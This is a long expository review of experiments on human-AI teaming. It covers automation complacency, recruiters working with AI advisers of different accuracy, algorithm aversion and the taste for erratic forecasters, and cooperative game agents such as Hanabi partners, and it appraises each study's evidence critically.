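Sanchez's experiment tested whether the timing of errors matters when their number stays the same. Sixty younger and sixty older adults drove a simulated harvesting machine for an hour while a warning system looked out for deer. They had to hold down the spacebar to see the field, and they could not steer a second display while holding it, so each look took time away from steering. The computer recorded every look, which measures monitoring more directly than detection rates or steering time. Sanchez, Rogers and colleagues later published the study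 as a journal article, *Understanding reliance on automation* (2014).

The warning system made 11 errors in 240 fifteen-second periods, so it was right 95.4% of the time. The errors came throughout the hour for a third of the participants, all in the first half for another third, and all in the second half for the rest. People looked at the field more often when errors came throughout than when they all came in the first half. The dissertation's discussion extends this finding to the group with errors in the second half, but its follow-up test was significant only for the comparison with the first-half group.

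The second-half group reported the least trust at the end of the session, although it had not checked the most over the hour. Its checking total included 30 minutes of perfect warnings, while its trust rating came straight after the errors. Sanchez attributes the low ratings to how recent the errors were. The time since the last error cannot explain them, because both the second-half group and the group with errors throughout saw their last one at minute 58. However, the second-half group had seen roughly twice as many errors in the final half hour as the group with errors throughout. Its low ratings may also reflect disappointment after a perfect first half hour, as Sanchez acknowledges.

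In the ball-catching game, people seemed slow to forgive a partner that started badly. Here, half an hour without errors was enough for the first-half group to report more trust than the second-half group. The warning system suddenly became perfect, whereas the ball-catching partner improved in small steps and still missed about a fifth of the balls at its best. An abrupt change may be easier to notice.

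People also learned which kind of error to expect. Half of them used a system whose errors were nearly all false alarms, and the other half used one whose errors were nearly all missed deer. Among younger adults who saw errors throughout the hour, almost everyone in both groups began by checking the field even during quiet periods, when there was no warning. By the halfway point, fewer than 20% of the false-alarm group checked in a typical quiet period, according to Sanchez's trend line. In the second half hour, about 65% of the other group were still checking during quiet periods.

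This was sensible, since quiet periods were nearly always safe with the first system and not with the second. But it left people exposed to the other kind of error, because someone who has learned that silence means safety will probably miss a deer that the system overlooks. Steadiness in the *kind* of error therefore has the same drawback as steadiness in the error rate, because people watch where the system has failed before and pay less attention to where it may fail next.

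No participant stopped checking entirely, and most underestimated the system's reliability, so this experiment gives no evidence that an hour with a 95% reliable aid produces blind trust.

### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

Unlike automation in a cockpit simulation, which runs in the background, an AI adviser gives the person a recommendation each time. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) tested whether a better adviser also makes people less attentive. The experiment varied the adviser's accuracy, not its consistency at a fixed accuracy, so it is more relevant to the effect of near-optimal agents than to the effect of variance.

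The argument starts from a simple model in which a worker can either accept the AI's recommendation or put in the effort to guarantee the right answer. The effort is worthwhile only if the AI's chance of error is above some threshold, say 10%. If the AI has a 15% chance of being wrong on every case, the worker checks everything and every decision is right. If the chance is 9%, the worker checks nothing and 91% of decisions are right, so the more accurate AI leads to worse decisions.

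The worker in this example is rational and is better off with the better AI, because the saved effort is worth more to them than the lost accuracy. Only an employer who cares about accuracy and does not make the effort is worse off. The result depends heavily on the assumption that effort always leads to the right answer. Dell'Acqua notes that the tension would remain, in a different form, if effort made the right answer more likely without guaranteeing it.

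Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters at their usual hourly rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each decided which of 44 applicants to interview for a job that required mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested adults' mathematics, so every decision had a known right answer. Recruiters worked alone or with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. They knew which kind they had, and practised on 12 applications with feedback, eight of them with the AI. The results come from the remaining 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

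| AI's accuracy alone | Recruiters followed the AI | Correct decisions | Score weighted by confidence (1–10) | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| 100% | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

The figures for the AI groups add each group's estimated effect to the average for recruiters without AI.

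Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better of two imperfect AIs made less effort and judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. The evidence on effort is partly convincing. Recruiters spent about 11 seconds longer per application with the 75% AI than with the 85% AI, a clear difference. But recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so the difference arose mainly because the weaker AI slowed people down. The paper's other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to open parts of an application, did not differ significantly.

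The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The two groups' shares of correct decisions differed by only one percentage point, well within chance (p = 0.52). The gap was larger on the score that also counts recruiters' confidence, but it was still borderline (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with more control variables). At most, this shows that the 75% AI led to better-placed confidence. There is little evidence that it improved choices about whom to interview.

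The follow rates also seem inconsistent with the accuracy figures. Together they imply that recruiters with the 75% AI followed 69% of its correct recommendations and only 5% of its wrong ones. People who were right 72% of the time on their own are unlikely to have rejected 95% of an AI's mistakes. The measure of following may not count every decision that matched the AI's, in which case the gap between the two groups' follow rates is uncertain too.

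More experienced recruiters were less willing to defer to the AI, even when they should have. The always-right AI raised the accuracy of less experienced recruiters by 17 percentage points and that of more experienced ones by 11. With the 75% accurate AI, the more experienced recruiters gained about three points and the less experienced almost nothing. These comparisons split groups that were already small, so they are suggestive at best.

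### The reply that the AI should work alone

In a 2024 blog post, *Human-AI collaboration: is it better when the human is asleep at the wheel?*, Jason Collins points out that the 85% accurate AI would have done much better without the recruiters, who changed enough of its recommendations to lower accuracy to 74%. Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI did no better than it would have done alone. These figures suggest that the recruiters, if anything, relied too little on the AI, and Collins argues that people should not be involved in simple prediction tasks like this one.

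Recruiters also overrode the always-right AI in 15% of cases, and they were wrong every time. The eight practice trials had given them little chance to learn how accurate their AI was. Over eight trials, an AI that is 75% accurate makes two mistakes on average, and one that is 85% accurate makes 1.2.

Collins also doubts the main comparison, because the instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" and the weaker one as performing "well", with similar changes elsewhere in the text. Recruiters may have responded to this wording rather than to the accuracy figures. Collins expects that the difference in accuracy would not replicate but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

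He also gives numbers showing that recruiters with the better AI were right slightly more often than recruiters with no AI. This corrects a popular retelling in Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which describes them as having made worse decisions. The experiment is still influential, and Harvard's HBS AI Institute presents it as part of its foundational research.

Collins's argument is strong for the task Dell'Acqua set, but weaker for hiring in general, because employers have reasons to keep a person involved that the experiment left out. For example, Dell'Acqua mentions that applicants can tailor their CVs to score well with the software. A recruiter might notice this when the AI does not. But the experiment included no such applicants, so it cannot show whether a recruiter with a good AI would still be alert enough to spot them.

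### Keeping people alert without making the agent worse

Making an agent deliberately unreliable is rarely worthwhile, despite what these experiments might suggest. In the flight simulation, the switching automation caught 72% of faults on average, so if the operator caught 80% of the rest, 5.6% got through. With steady automation that caught 87.5%, the operator needed to catch 55% of the rest to do as well. The group using it apparently fell short of that, since its combined results were worse. With steady automation that caught 99%, only 1% would get through even if the operator caught nothing.

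The near-optimal agent loses this advantage if it sometimes breaks down completely. If its operator never looks and nothing is caught during a breakdown, a complete breakdown in about one block out of 21 would raise the share of missed faults to 5.6%. The 1992 report suggests that complacency could limit performance after a total failure even when automation had been 99% to 100% reliable, but the experiment did not test automation that reliable.

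A better approach is to keep the agent accurate and occasionally return the task to the person. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that this improved people's monitoring of automation, whether a model or the person's own performance determined when to reallocate the task.

Another experiment in the 1992 report suggests that short periods of automation do little harm to skill. Twenty-four people did three tasks by hand for ten minutes, and most of them then had one task automated for ten minutes before taking it back. Their performance before and after automation did not differ significantly. But of the irregularities planted while a task was automated, people later reported noticing only 50% in steering, 40% in gauge monitoring and 25% in fuel management. The researchers avoided asking about irregularities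 after every block so that people would not start looking for them.

Returning the task to the person uses some of the labour that automation was meant to save, which is hardest to justify when the agent has made no mistakes for a long time. But that is also when the person is least likely to be watching, because people come to rely on a consistent agent and become less likely to catch its next failure. Likewise, a programmer who has approved a long run of good actions by a coding agent is less likely to catch a bad one.

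## Experiments on choosing between steady and erratic forecasters

The monitoring experiments gave people an agent. Other experiments let people choose whose forecasts to use, and many pick the more variable source. This is a form of delegation, because people choose before they see the forecasts that will count and, in most of the experiments, cannot change them afterwards.

### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

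*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with about 2,400 people. Participants predicted how business-school students had ranked among their classmates, or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. In four of the experiments, the researchers randomly assigned participants to first see practice forecasts by a human, a statistical model, both or neither. Everyone then chose whether the human's or the model's later forecasts would determine their bonus. The human was the participant themselves, except in one experiment, where it was an earlier participant.

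The human forecasts had 15% to 29% more error than the model's in forecasts about students and 90% to 97% more in forecasts about states. But in all four experiments, people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it. Of those who had seen both the human and the model forecast, 83% had seen the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to bet on it. Seeing the human's errors did not significantly reduce bets on the human. Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, and conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

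Other researchers often use the term more loosely. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that people cite the 2015 paper as if it measured how often people use algorithms in general. But most of that paper's participants who had no information about the model's performance chose the model. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses the term for any rejection of correct advice, which is underreliance as defined earlier.

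Some of the lost confidence was justified. In the larger airline experiment, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to get 17. The model actually got about 6 right, and people got about 2. In the student experiments, the model's lead was also hard to see. Its forecasts were within five percentiles of the truth about 18% of the time, compared with 14% for participants. Over 15 practice forecasts, the model would have been that close about 2.7 times and the participant 2.1 times.

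The airline task is harder to explain this way, since the model was off by about four ranks and people by about eight. In the larger experiment, among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

### Why a chance of being exactly right appeals

In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (2020), which reports nine studies with 4,820 people, Berkeley Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti proposed a different reason why people reject algorithms. They argue that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, so each additional unit of error bothers them less than the one before. For example, an increase in error from 0 to 1 feels worse than an increase from 10 to 11.

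A square root captures this pattern. If the felt loss is the square root of the error, the first unit costs 1 and the eleventh costs about 0.15. Suppose one forecaster is always off by 4, and another is exactly right half the time and off by 9 the other half:

| | Steady forecaster | Erratic forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 4 | 4.5 |
| Average squared error | 16 | 40.5 |
| Average felt loss (square root) | 2 | 1.5 |

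The steady forecaster has a lower average error and a much lower squared error, the measure used in the earlier formula for blending two estimates. Someone with the square-root loss still prefers the erratic forecaster, and would do so until its bad forecasts were off by 16, when its average error would be twice the steady forecaster's. The same preference holds if the loss is the error raised to any power below about 0.85.

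The erratic forecaster's advantage depends on its good forecasts being exactly right. If they were off by 1, its felt loss would rise to 2 and the advantage would disappear.

Dietvorst and Bharti found that people preferred methods with more variable performance, all else being equal. According to Chicago Booth, Dietvorst's business school, participants in one experiment paid more to upgrade to a model with a better chance of perfection than to other models with the same average performance and expected earnings.

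Their theory also predicts when people will reject an algorithm. If chance adds or subtracts 1 from an outcome, an algorithm that forecasts the middle is always off by 1. Dietvorst describes human forecasters as "a little worse on average, but they could do anything." Dietvorst and Bharti gave people tasks with different amounts of randomness and a choice between their own forecasts and those of the best possible algorithm. As randomness increased, people became more likely to choose their own, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. Their choices depended more on a belief that their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect.

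Diminishing sensitivity does not explain the 2015 experiments well. People in every group thought the model was more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast, and it was. After seeing the model perform, people expected about 15 exact forecasts from it instead of 30, and its perceived lead over their own forecasts shrank from 14 states to 6, as the theory requires. But they still expected the model to do better, so people who wanted only the best chance of a perfect forecast should have chosen it. Diminishing sensitivity may contribute to algorithm aversion, but explaining the 2015 results also requires something else, such as a harsher judgment of machines.

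### Tests with equal and unequal average errors

*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports 16 further studies. In one, 250 people read that a garden's flowers had up to five spotted petals, with a mean of 3.2, a median of 4 and a most common value of 5. Asked to predict the next flower, 68% answered within half a petal of 5. When other participants chose among three models, 61% chose the one that predicted 5, 26% the one that predicted the median and 13% the one that predicted the mean. Confusion probably doesn't explain these choices, because people who did better on a short test of numerical skill were more likely to predict the most common value.

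Participants also rated how happy they would be with forecasts of the flowers that were off by different amounts. On a nine-point scale, happiness fell by 2.3 points between a perfect forecast and one off by 1, and by less than 1 point for each further unit. For bets on a die, the first unit of error lowered happiness by 5.3 points and each later unit by at most 0.2, which is natural because any miss loses the bet.

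Four experiments offered models for a forecast that determined a bonus. The average errors below follow from the forecasts that participants saw.

| Steadier model | More erratic model | Average errors (steadier, erratic) | Chose the erratic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off by 1 on eight trials, by 8 on one | Exact on eight trials, off by 9 on one | 1.8, 1.0 | 87% |
| Off by 1 to 7 on all nine trials | Exact on six trials, off by 3, 7 and 11 on the rest | 3.2, 2.3 | 87% |
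| Off by 1 on all ten trials | Exact on two trials, off by 4 on four and by 8 on four | 1.0, 4.8 | 8% |
| Always off by 1 | Exact half the time, off by 2 the other half | 1.0, 1.0 | 51%, against 36% for the steadier model |

Both 87% results are weaker evidence for diminishing sensitivity than they look, because the erratic model also had the lower average error in each case, so a person who wanted small errors would have chosen it too. The results do show that people tolerate rare large misses that someone minimising squared error would avoid. In the experiment with three large misses, Dietvorst paid people according to squared error, and choosing the erratic model cost them about 6 cents from an expected bonus of $1.07.

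The 8% result shows that the preference for variance has a limit. Nearly everyone gave up two exact hits in ten to avoid misses of 4 and 8, so people were not just counting perfect forecasts. The square-root rule predicts the same choice.

The last experiment is the cleanest because both models had the same average error and earned the same expected bonus. About 500 people practised on 20 forecasts, seeing one of the two models' answers each time, and then chose between that model and their own judgment. Their own forecasts were off by 1.77 on average, and only 11 people beat the model during practice. Of those who saw the erratic model, 51% chose it, compared with 36% of those who saw the steady one. Variance raised adoption by 15 percentage points, but almost half of the people who saw the erratic model still preferred their own, worse forecasts, even though the model was exactly right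 half the time.

The rise in adoption could justify a slightly worse model. If those who rejected the model still had an average error of 1.77, the group offered the erratic model would do at least as well as the group offered the steady one until the erratic model's average error reached about 1.23. This estimate assumes adoption would stay at 51% as the model got worse.

However, *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms*, a representative survey about uses such as credit scoring and predicting reoffending, found no sign of diminishing sensitivity to algorithms' errors and no link between people's taste for risk and the errors they would accept. These results may not conflict with Dietvorst's, because the survey measured how many wrong decisions people would accept, while his experiments concerned how far off a forecast was. People could mind the tenth wrong decision as much as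 the first and still care little whether a temperature forecast is off by ten degrees or eleven.

### What changes when the person can correct the agent

Players in the missile game did better when the agent's aiming error was constant, but participants who compared Dietvorst's models preferred erratic forecasters. This may be because the players could correct the agent, while Dietvorst's participants had to use the chosen forecast unchanged.

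In the experiment with a single large miss, the steadier model's forecast was exactly 1 higher than the erratic model's on every trial. Anyone allowed to subtract 1 could have turned the less popular model's forecasts into the more popular model's, and so would have had no reason to prefer either.

Correction can also favour the erratic source. Take the forecasters from the square-root example, and suppose that a person working alone is off by 5 on average:

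- If the person can only accept the forecasts, the steady source is slightly better, with an average error of 4 against 4.5.
- If the steady source is always 4 too high, and the person learns this, its error falls to zero while the erratic source's stays at 4.5.
- If the person can recognise the erratic source's bad forecasts and replace them with their own, its error falls to 2.5. The steady source stays at 4 if it is as often too high as too low.

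A one-off choice does not measure what the person can detect. It also leaves out monitoring, since someone who picks an erratic forecaster for a bonus does not have to watch it or undo its mistakes.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were considerably more likely to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and that the amount of adjustment allowed mattered little. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals. When people could not change the model's forecasts, 51% chose to use it, compared with 74% when they could shift each forecast by up to 50 bicycles.

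The average error was 128 bicycles in the group that could not adjust the forecasts, 110 in the group that could adjust them slightly, and 100 in a group that always saw the forecasts and could change them freely. The model alone was off by about 80, so people with free control still made its forecasts worse on average. But of the 68 participants who beat the model, 67 had access to its forecasts. A person who refuses an algorithm in an all-or-nothing choice may therefore use it in a shared task, and sometimes improve on it. Neither of these papers compared a steady algorithm with an erratic one, so they do not show whether control weakens the preference for variance.

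Dietvorst studied people choosing a source for a single forecast and suggests that they might care more about average error when making many. Over 100 forecasts, the steady source in the square-root example accumulates 400 units of error and the erratic one 450, so someone who judges the total would choose the steady source. Someone who feels each miss separately would still choose the erratic one, because its felt losses add up to 150, compared with 200 for the steady source. Players in the aiming game fire dozens of shots and see a score for the whole round, which probably draws their attention to the total.

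The taste for variance should matter least when an agent is nearly always exact, because an erratic rival then has little room to be exact more often. In a video for Chicago Booth, Dietvorst argues that people happily use calculators because they are essentially always right, but abandon the best blackjack strategy because even perfect play loses about as many hands as it wins. Diminishing sensitivity applies to tasks where an agent can be nearly right, such as estimating cost or travel time. On those tasks, a person may prefer an agent that is sometimes perfect to a steadier one that would leave the team with less error. Diminishing sensitivity does not explain choices where answers are simply right or wrong, as in the quiz tournament, because all wrong answers are then equally wrong.

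## Experiments with teammates of unequal skill

In shared tasks where the person keeps acting alongside the agent, instead of handing over the decision as with a forecaster, each one's moves change what the other can usefully do. A stronger agent scores more through its own moves but may leave the person with less to contribute, so the team gains only if the agent adds more than the person's contribution falls. In several experiments, the agent that performed best alone was not the best teammate, although the harm to the team was often small or short-lived.

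### An agent that takes whatever it can reach

Mayer and colleagues paired 287 people with an agent in the target-chasing game. A person clicked on a moving target and their avatar flew to intercept it. Targets were worth up to 15 points, and the team's score was the sum of both players' points. The basic agent planned up to three interceptions ahead. The researchers built five versions of it, which differed in how they treated the person's plans.

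| Agent | How it chose targets | Preferred when targets were scarce | Preferred when targets were plentiful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | The best for itself, including those the person was chasing | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | The best, except those the person was about to reach | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Like Omit, but only in the half of the arena away from the person | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but paused between targets for about as long as the person did | 50% | 54% |
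| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but went for the lowest-value targets | 67% | 44% |

Each person played with two of the agents, once with at most five targets on the screen and once with at most 15, and then chose the agent they preferred. Each agent's percentage is how often people preferred it to the other agent they played with.

The Ignorant agent scored more than any other agent at both densities, and people scored least when they played with it. When targets were scarce, its teams still had the highest total, with the Omit agent's teams close behind. When targets were plentiful, the Omit agent's teams were slightly ahead, though the difference could be due to chance. So the most selfish agent's teams scored about as well as any others, and leaving the person's targets alone lowered the team's score little or not at all.

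A "steal" annoys the person more than it harms the score, because the team gets the points whoever collects them and loses only the time the person spent flying towards the target. With 15 targets on the screen, the two players rarely want the same one, which may be why the person's score depended less on the agent in that condition.

People's preferences varied far more between agents than the team scores did. About four in five rejected the Ignorant agent, whichever agent they compared it with. Neither the agent's score nor the person's own score predicted which agent people chose. They preferred agents whose scores were close to their own, and they minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. When targets were scarce, they also avoided agents that stole from them.

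These predictors are hard to separate with only five agents, because the Ignorant agent both stole the most and outscored its partner by the most. Equal scores alone did not make an agent popular. People scored highest with the Delay agent when targets were scarce, but only half of them preferred it. Each agent appeared in about 115 comparisons, so gaps of a few percentage points between the popular agents mean little.

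The Bottom-Feeder agent shows that a weak partner's value depends on the task. When targets were scarce, it took the low-value ones left over while the person took the valuable ones. When targets were plentiful, it spent its time on nearly worthless ones even though better ones were all around it, and people rated it less competent than every other agent.

Mayer and colleagues also made every agent stick to its plan unless a new one was at least 20% better. An agent that switches whenever it finds a slightly better plan earns more points in theory, but people in pilot studies found it erratic. The 20% threshold made the agents easier to plan around.

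The main experiment had no solo rounds, so it cannot show synergy. The considerate agents also had an unusual advantage, because they knew from the person's click exactly which target the person wanted, whereas in most work an agent would have to guess.

### Replacing a human player with a stronger machine

In the interception game, the selfish agent made up for most of what its partner lost. In *Super Mario Meets AI*, an experiment by Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025), the stronger player did not make up for the loss. Pairs of people played a video game in which they carried ingredients from a table. Two pairs shared a screen and had to avoid bumping into each other. After six one-minute rounds, the researchers replaced one member of some teams with the game's built-in AI player for another six rounds.

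In a 2024 interview with Harvard Business Review, Kogut said that in solo play the AI collected 7.5 ingredients a round, people collected 6.4, and only 3% of people beat the AI. If teammates' solo results added up, replacing one of two average players with the AI would have raised a team's total from 12.8 to 13.9, a gain of about 9%.

Teams with an AI player collected 8% fewer ingredients in their first round than teams that had kept both people. The gap halved over the next four rounds and disappeared in the last. Over all six rounds, the loss averaged about 4%, or three ingredients. Even in the last round, the teams with an AI player had gained nothing from their stronger member.

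Any new partner disrupts a pair that has practised together, so the researchers also brought in new human players. Kogut says that only the AI players disrupted the neighbouring team too. All-human teams that shared a screen with an AI player did worse in the first round after the change, and they accounted for as much of the overall drop as the teams the AI had joined.

In surveys, 84% of respondents preferred to play with their human teammate, although a good team result earned everyone a bonus. Kogut says that the AI made teams less sociable, which reduced people's motivation, effort and trust. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's earlier experiment put in less effort for a different reason. They could let a good AI do the work, whereas a player in this game who slows down collects less.

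The loss fell mainly on weaker players. The best players' teams collected slightly more after the AI joined, and Kogut recommends that companies give AI teammates to their most skilled workers first. A party game is weak evidence for that recommendation, especially since the loss faded within six minutes of play and the AI was a standard game character that nobody had designed to cooperate. The experiment does show that a team can do worse with a stronger teammate even when the players' solo scores add up to a predicted gain, at least until people adapt. Pooled evidence from many experiments also links losses to teams in which the AI is the stronger partner.

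### Partners whose moves make no sense

In the card game Hanabi, an agent can frustrate its partner without getting in the way. Players work together to stack cards of each colour in order, for a maximum score of 25. They see each other's cards but not their own, and can communicate only through a limited number of hints, such as pointing out every red card in the other's hand. A good hint therefore has to convey more than its literal meaning. Experienced players, for example, may point out a single card to mean "play this now".

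In an experiment reported by MIT Lincoln Laboratory in 2021, 29 people played one series of games with a rule-based agent and another with a learned one, without knowing which was which. Programmers had written the first agent's rules by hand. The second had learned by reinforcement learning, trying out moves and repeating those that led to higher scores. Paired with an AI it had not trained with, it had achieved the highest score on record for such a pair, so the researchers expected it to do better with people too.

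Team scores with the rule-based and learned agents did not differ significantly, but all 29 participants preferred the rule-based agent. One called that agent dumb but workable. Participants found the learned agent unpredictable and disliked it even when the team scored well. Most considered themselves experts at the game, and these participants gave up on the learned agent more often than the others did.

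A learned agent can play well with its training partners and still seem to make bad moves with a person. If those partners always read a hint in a particular way, giving that hint is the best move with them. A person who reads it differently, and can't ask what it meant, may throw away the card they were supposed to play.

A study of one learned agent with 29 players cannot show that people dislike learned agents in general, and later evidence contradicts that idea. Siu, Peña and colleagues (*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, 2025) had 241 people each play with two of eight agents. Participants played four games with each agent, of which the last three counted, and rated the teamwork on mutual understanding, trust, predictability and how well the team would do in future.

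Agents trained by off-belief learning, which makes an agent act on what the game reveals instead of on a private code, received some of the highest ratings. The best of these was also the strongest agent when playing with a copy of itself, with an average score of 24.2. Another learned agent, Other-Play, scored 23.9 with its own copy but received much lower ratings. Other-Play also did best when paired with a range of unfamiliar AIs, averaging 16.4 points against 13.5 for the strongest off-belief agent. An agent's score with unfamiliar AIs was evidently a poor guide to how people would rate it.

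The two studies agree less than Siu and colleagues suggest. In 2025, participants gave similar ratings to Other-Play, a learned agent, and the rule-based SmartBot, which the researchers describe as largely supporting the earlier work. But the 2021 experiment used the same two kinds of agent and found a clear preference for the rule-based one. The larger 2025 group was probably less expert, and it rated teamwork after each set of games, so the dislike of the learned agent may be strongest among experienced players who have to choose between the two.

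Siu and colleagues then tested how well ratings could be predicted from measures taken in games between AIs and from the scores that participants and agents reached together. The correlation between a team's score and the person's rating was 0.35 with a randomly playing agent included and 0.20 without it. Without the random agent, the score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. The best predictor, a measure of how closely the players' moves were linked, had a correlation of 0.33 without that agent and accounted for about 11%.

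Luck may explain part of the weak link with scores, because a participant's score came from three games with shuffled cards, while the measures from games between AIs were averages over hundreds of games. Those measures, however, give only one value per agent. Without the random agent, the correlations compare just seven agents, so any quality that happens to rank them in the right order will look like a cause.

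Siu and colleagues argue that people react badly to moves that look irrational, such as discarding a card that the agent should have known it could play. They estimate that a rise of one percentage point in the frequency of this mistake lowers the teamwork rating by 9 points out of 35. None of the seven agents made the mistake in more than about 0.5% of its moves, so the estimate extends well beyond the data. Within the observed range, the predicted drop is at most 4.5 points.

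More direct evidence comes from a button that participants could press when a partner's move seemed questionable. Of the presses that followed an agent playing a card, 43% came after a card that the agent should have known would fail. Of the presses that followed a discard, only 13% came after the agent had mistakenly discarded a playable card. Many of the questioned moves were therefore not clear errors, and some may have been good moves that the person did not understand.

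A strong agent might do better to avoid moves that look wrong to people, or to explain them. Siu and colleagues suggest both, and the Lincoln Laboratory team expected explanations to restore trust, but neither experiment tested this. An agent that avoided every such move would also lose points whenever the best move was one that people could not follow.

### Good advice for someone who follows only some of it

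The agents in these games made their own moves, so they could steal a target or waste a card. Dieckow and Murena (2026) show in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that an agent that only makes suggestions can also do harm, even if every suggestion is the best possible move.

In their example, a player makes at most two choices. Going left at the start ends the game with half a point. Going right leads to a second choice, where right earns a full point and left loses one. The best play is to go right twice. An inexperienced player who always goes left at the start gets half a point every time, and would choose at random if they ever reached the second choice.

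Suppose an assistant suggests going right each time, and the player accepts each suggestion with probability α. With probability 1 − α the player ignores the first suggestion and takes the half point. With probability α they go right. They then earn the full point if they accept again, and if they do not, their random choice is worth zero on average. The expected score is

(1 − α)/2 + α²

This exceeds half a point only if α is above one half. A player who accepts 80% of suggestions averages 0.74 points. One who accepts 25% averages 0.44, which is worse than playing without help.

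The first suggestion, to go right, fails because it is the best opening only for someone who will go right again, and is a poor one if they will then guess. A driver may meet the same problem when a navigation app proposes a faster route with six unmarked turns, since taking the exit and then ignoring the directions is worse than staying on the motorway.

The assistant can avoid the harm by taking the player's likely behaviour into account. This player earns α points on average after reaching the second choice, so the assistant should suggest "right" at the start only if α is above one half, and otherwise suggest the safe half point. Dieckow and Murena prove that an assistant never leaves a person worse off than playing alone if it knows exactly how that person plays and accepts advice, and plans accordingly.

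The result assumes that the player decides separately at each step whether to accept the suggestion. A player who instead follows either both suggestions or neither gets a full point for following both and half a point for following neither. With a 25% chance of following both, they average 0.63 points, so the advice helps them. Two people with the same acceptance rate can therefore get opposite results from an agent's advice.

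In practice, the assistant has to estimate how the person behaves. Dieckow and Murena tested an assistant that updates its estimate after each move, using simulated users who had to cross a grid. When users accepted 30% of suggestions or fewer, this assistant did much better than one that always suggested the best move. It lost the most when it overestimated how often users would accept, because it then led them into positions they could escape only by making more good moves. In another simulation, users became less likely to accept suggestions as they received more of them, and the assistant learned to save its advice for critical moments.

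Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, tested a similar idea with people. Participants steered a simulated robot across a frozen lake with hidden slippery squares. The person and the robot could each see only part of the danger, and both made mistakes about it. The robot could carry out the person's move, refuse it, or make a different one, and the person could then accept or oppose the robot's choice.

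In an experiment with 30 people, team performance and people's preferences varied with how the robot intervened. Another experiment, with 28 people, tested a robot that started with an uncertain estimate of its partner's willingness to comply, updated it after each response, and chose its interventions accordingly. This raised team performance, people's trust and their willingness to comply. The robot could override people as well as advise them, so the experiment does not directly test the problem with suggestions.

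An agent that shares the controls has another way to protect a person from a bad follow-up move. In 2018, Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine described a copilot that learned to estimate how good each possible control input was. It ruled out inputs that fell too far below the best one, then carried out the remaining input closest to what the person had entered. A single setting determined how much control the person had, from none to complete. In a spacecraft-landing game, the person knew where to land and the copilot was better at keeping the craft stable. People landed more successfully with the copilot than without it.

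Such a copilot would remove the danger from Dieckow and Murena's example. If it allowed any move valued within 0.6 points of the best, the player could still go left at the start and take the half point. If they went right, the copilot would block the losing move, so it would be safe to encourage them to go right, however rarely they took advice. The player gives up some control, though, and the method works only if the copilot's estimates are good enough to tell a poor move from a harmless preference.

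### Noise that improves a teammate

In most of the experiments on consistency, erratic behavior made an agent less useful, but Rodriguez (2023), in *"Good Enough" Agents*, reports a team that did better with erratic agents. Each of 104 people controlled one of three pursuers trying to catch a faster target in a square arena, and agents controlled the other two. The "chaser" headed for the target's current position, and the "interceptor" headed for where the target was going.

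For half of the participants, both agents were reliable and headed for the wrong place about 10% of the time. For the other half, the agents headed for the wrong place about 75% of the time, because the program randomly shifted the point they were aiming for. Teams played 20 rounds of 30 seconds.

| | Reliable agents | Erratic agents |
|---|---|---|
| Person's captures per round | 1.45 | 1.38 |
| Chaser's captures | 0.85 | 1.23 |
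| Interceptor's captures | 1.20 | 1.26 |
| Team's captures | 3.50 | 3.87 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the chaser. The reliable chaser followed the target round the edge of the arena and rarely caught it, since the target was faster. Random shifts sent the unreliable chaser across the middle, where it cut the target off much as the interceptor did, and forced the target to try new routes. Because the noise made up for a poor strategy, the "unreliable" chaser was probably the more capable one, so the experiment does not show that people work better with a weaker partner. People caught slightly fewer targets with the unreliable agents, although the difference was not significant.

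The improvement was also modest. Rodriguez's test statistic implies that a randomly chosen round with erratic agents would beat one with reliable agents about 55% of the time, counting ties as half. The test treated all 2,080 rounds as independent, although each person played 20 of them, so the difference is less certain than its p-value suggests.

Rodriguez also asked whether trust and awareness explain how reliability affects performance. To measure awareness, the experiment froze the game three times and had participants place every player from memory and show which way each was heading. People who did this better caught more targets. In a statistical model of the links between the measures, awareness was the strongest predictor of both individual and team captures. People who trusted the agents more were also more aware.

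That runs against the usual result in monitoring experiments, where people who trust automation tend to watch it less. Rodriguez's explanation is that nobody could easily catch the target alone, so people had to follow their teammates' movements to make use of them. Trust may lead people to pay more attention to a partner when they need to build on its moves, even though it makes watching a system that works in the background seem unnecessary.

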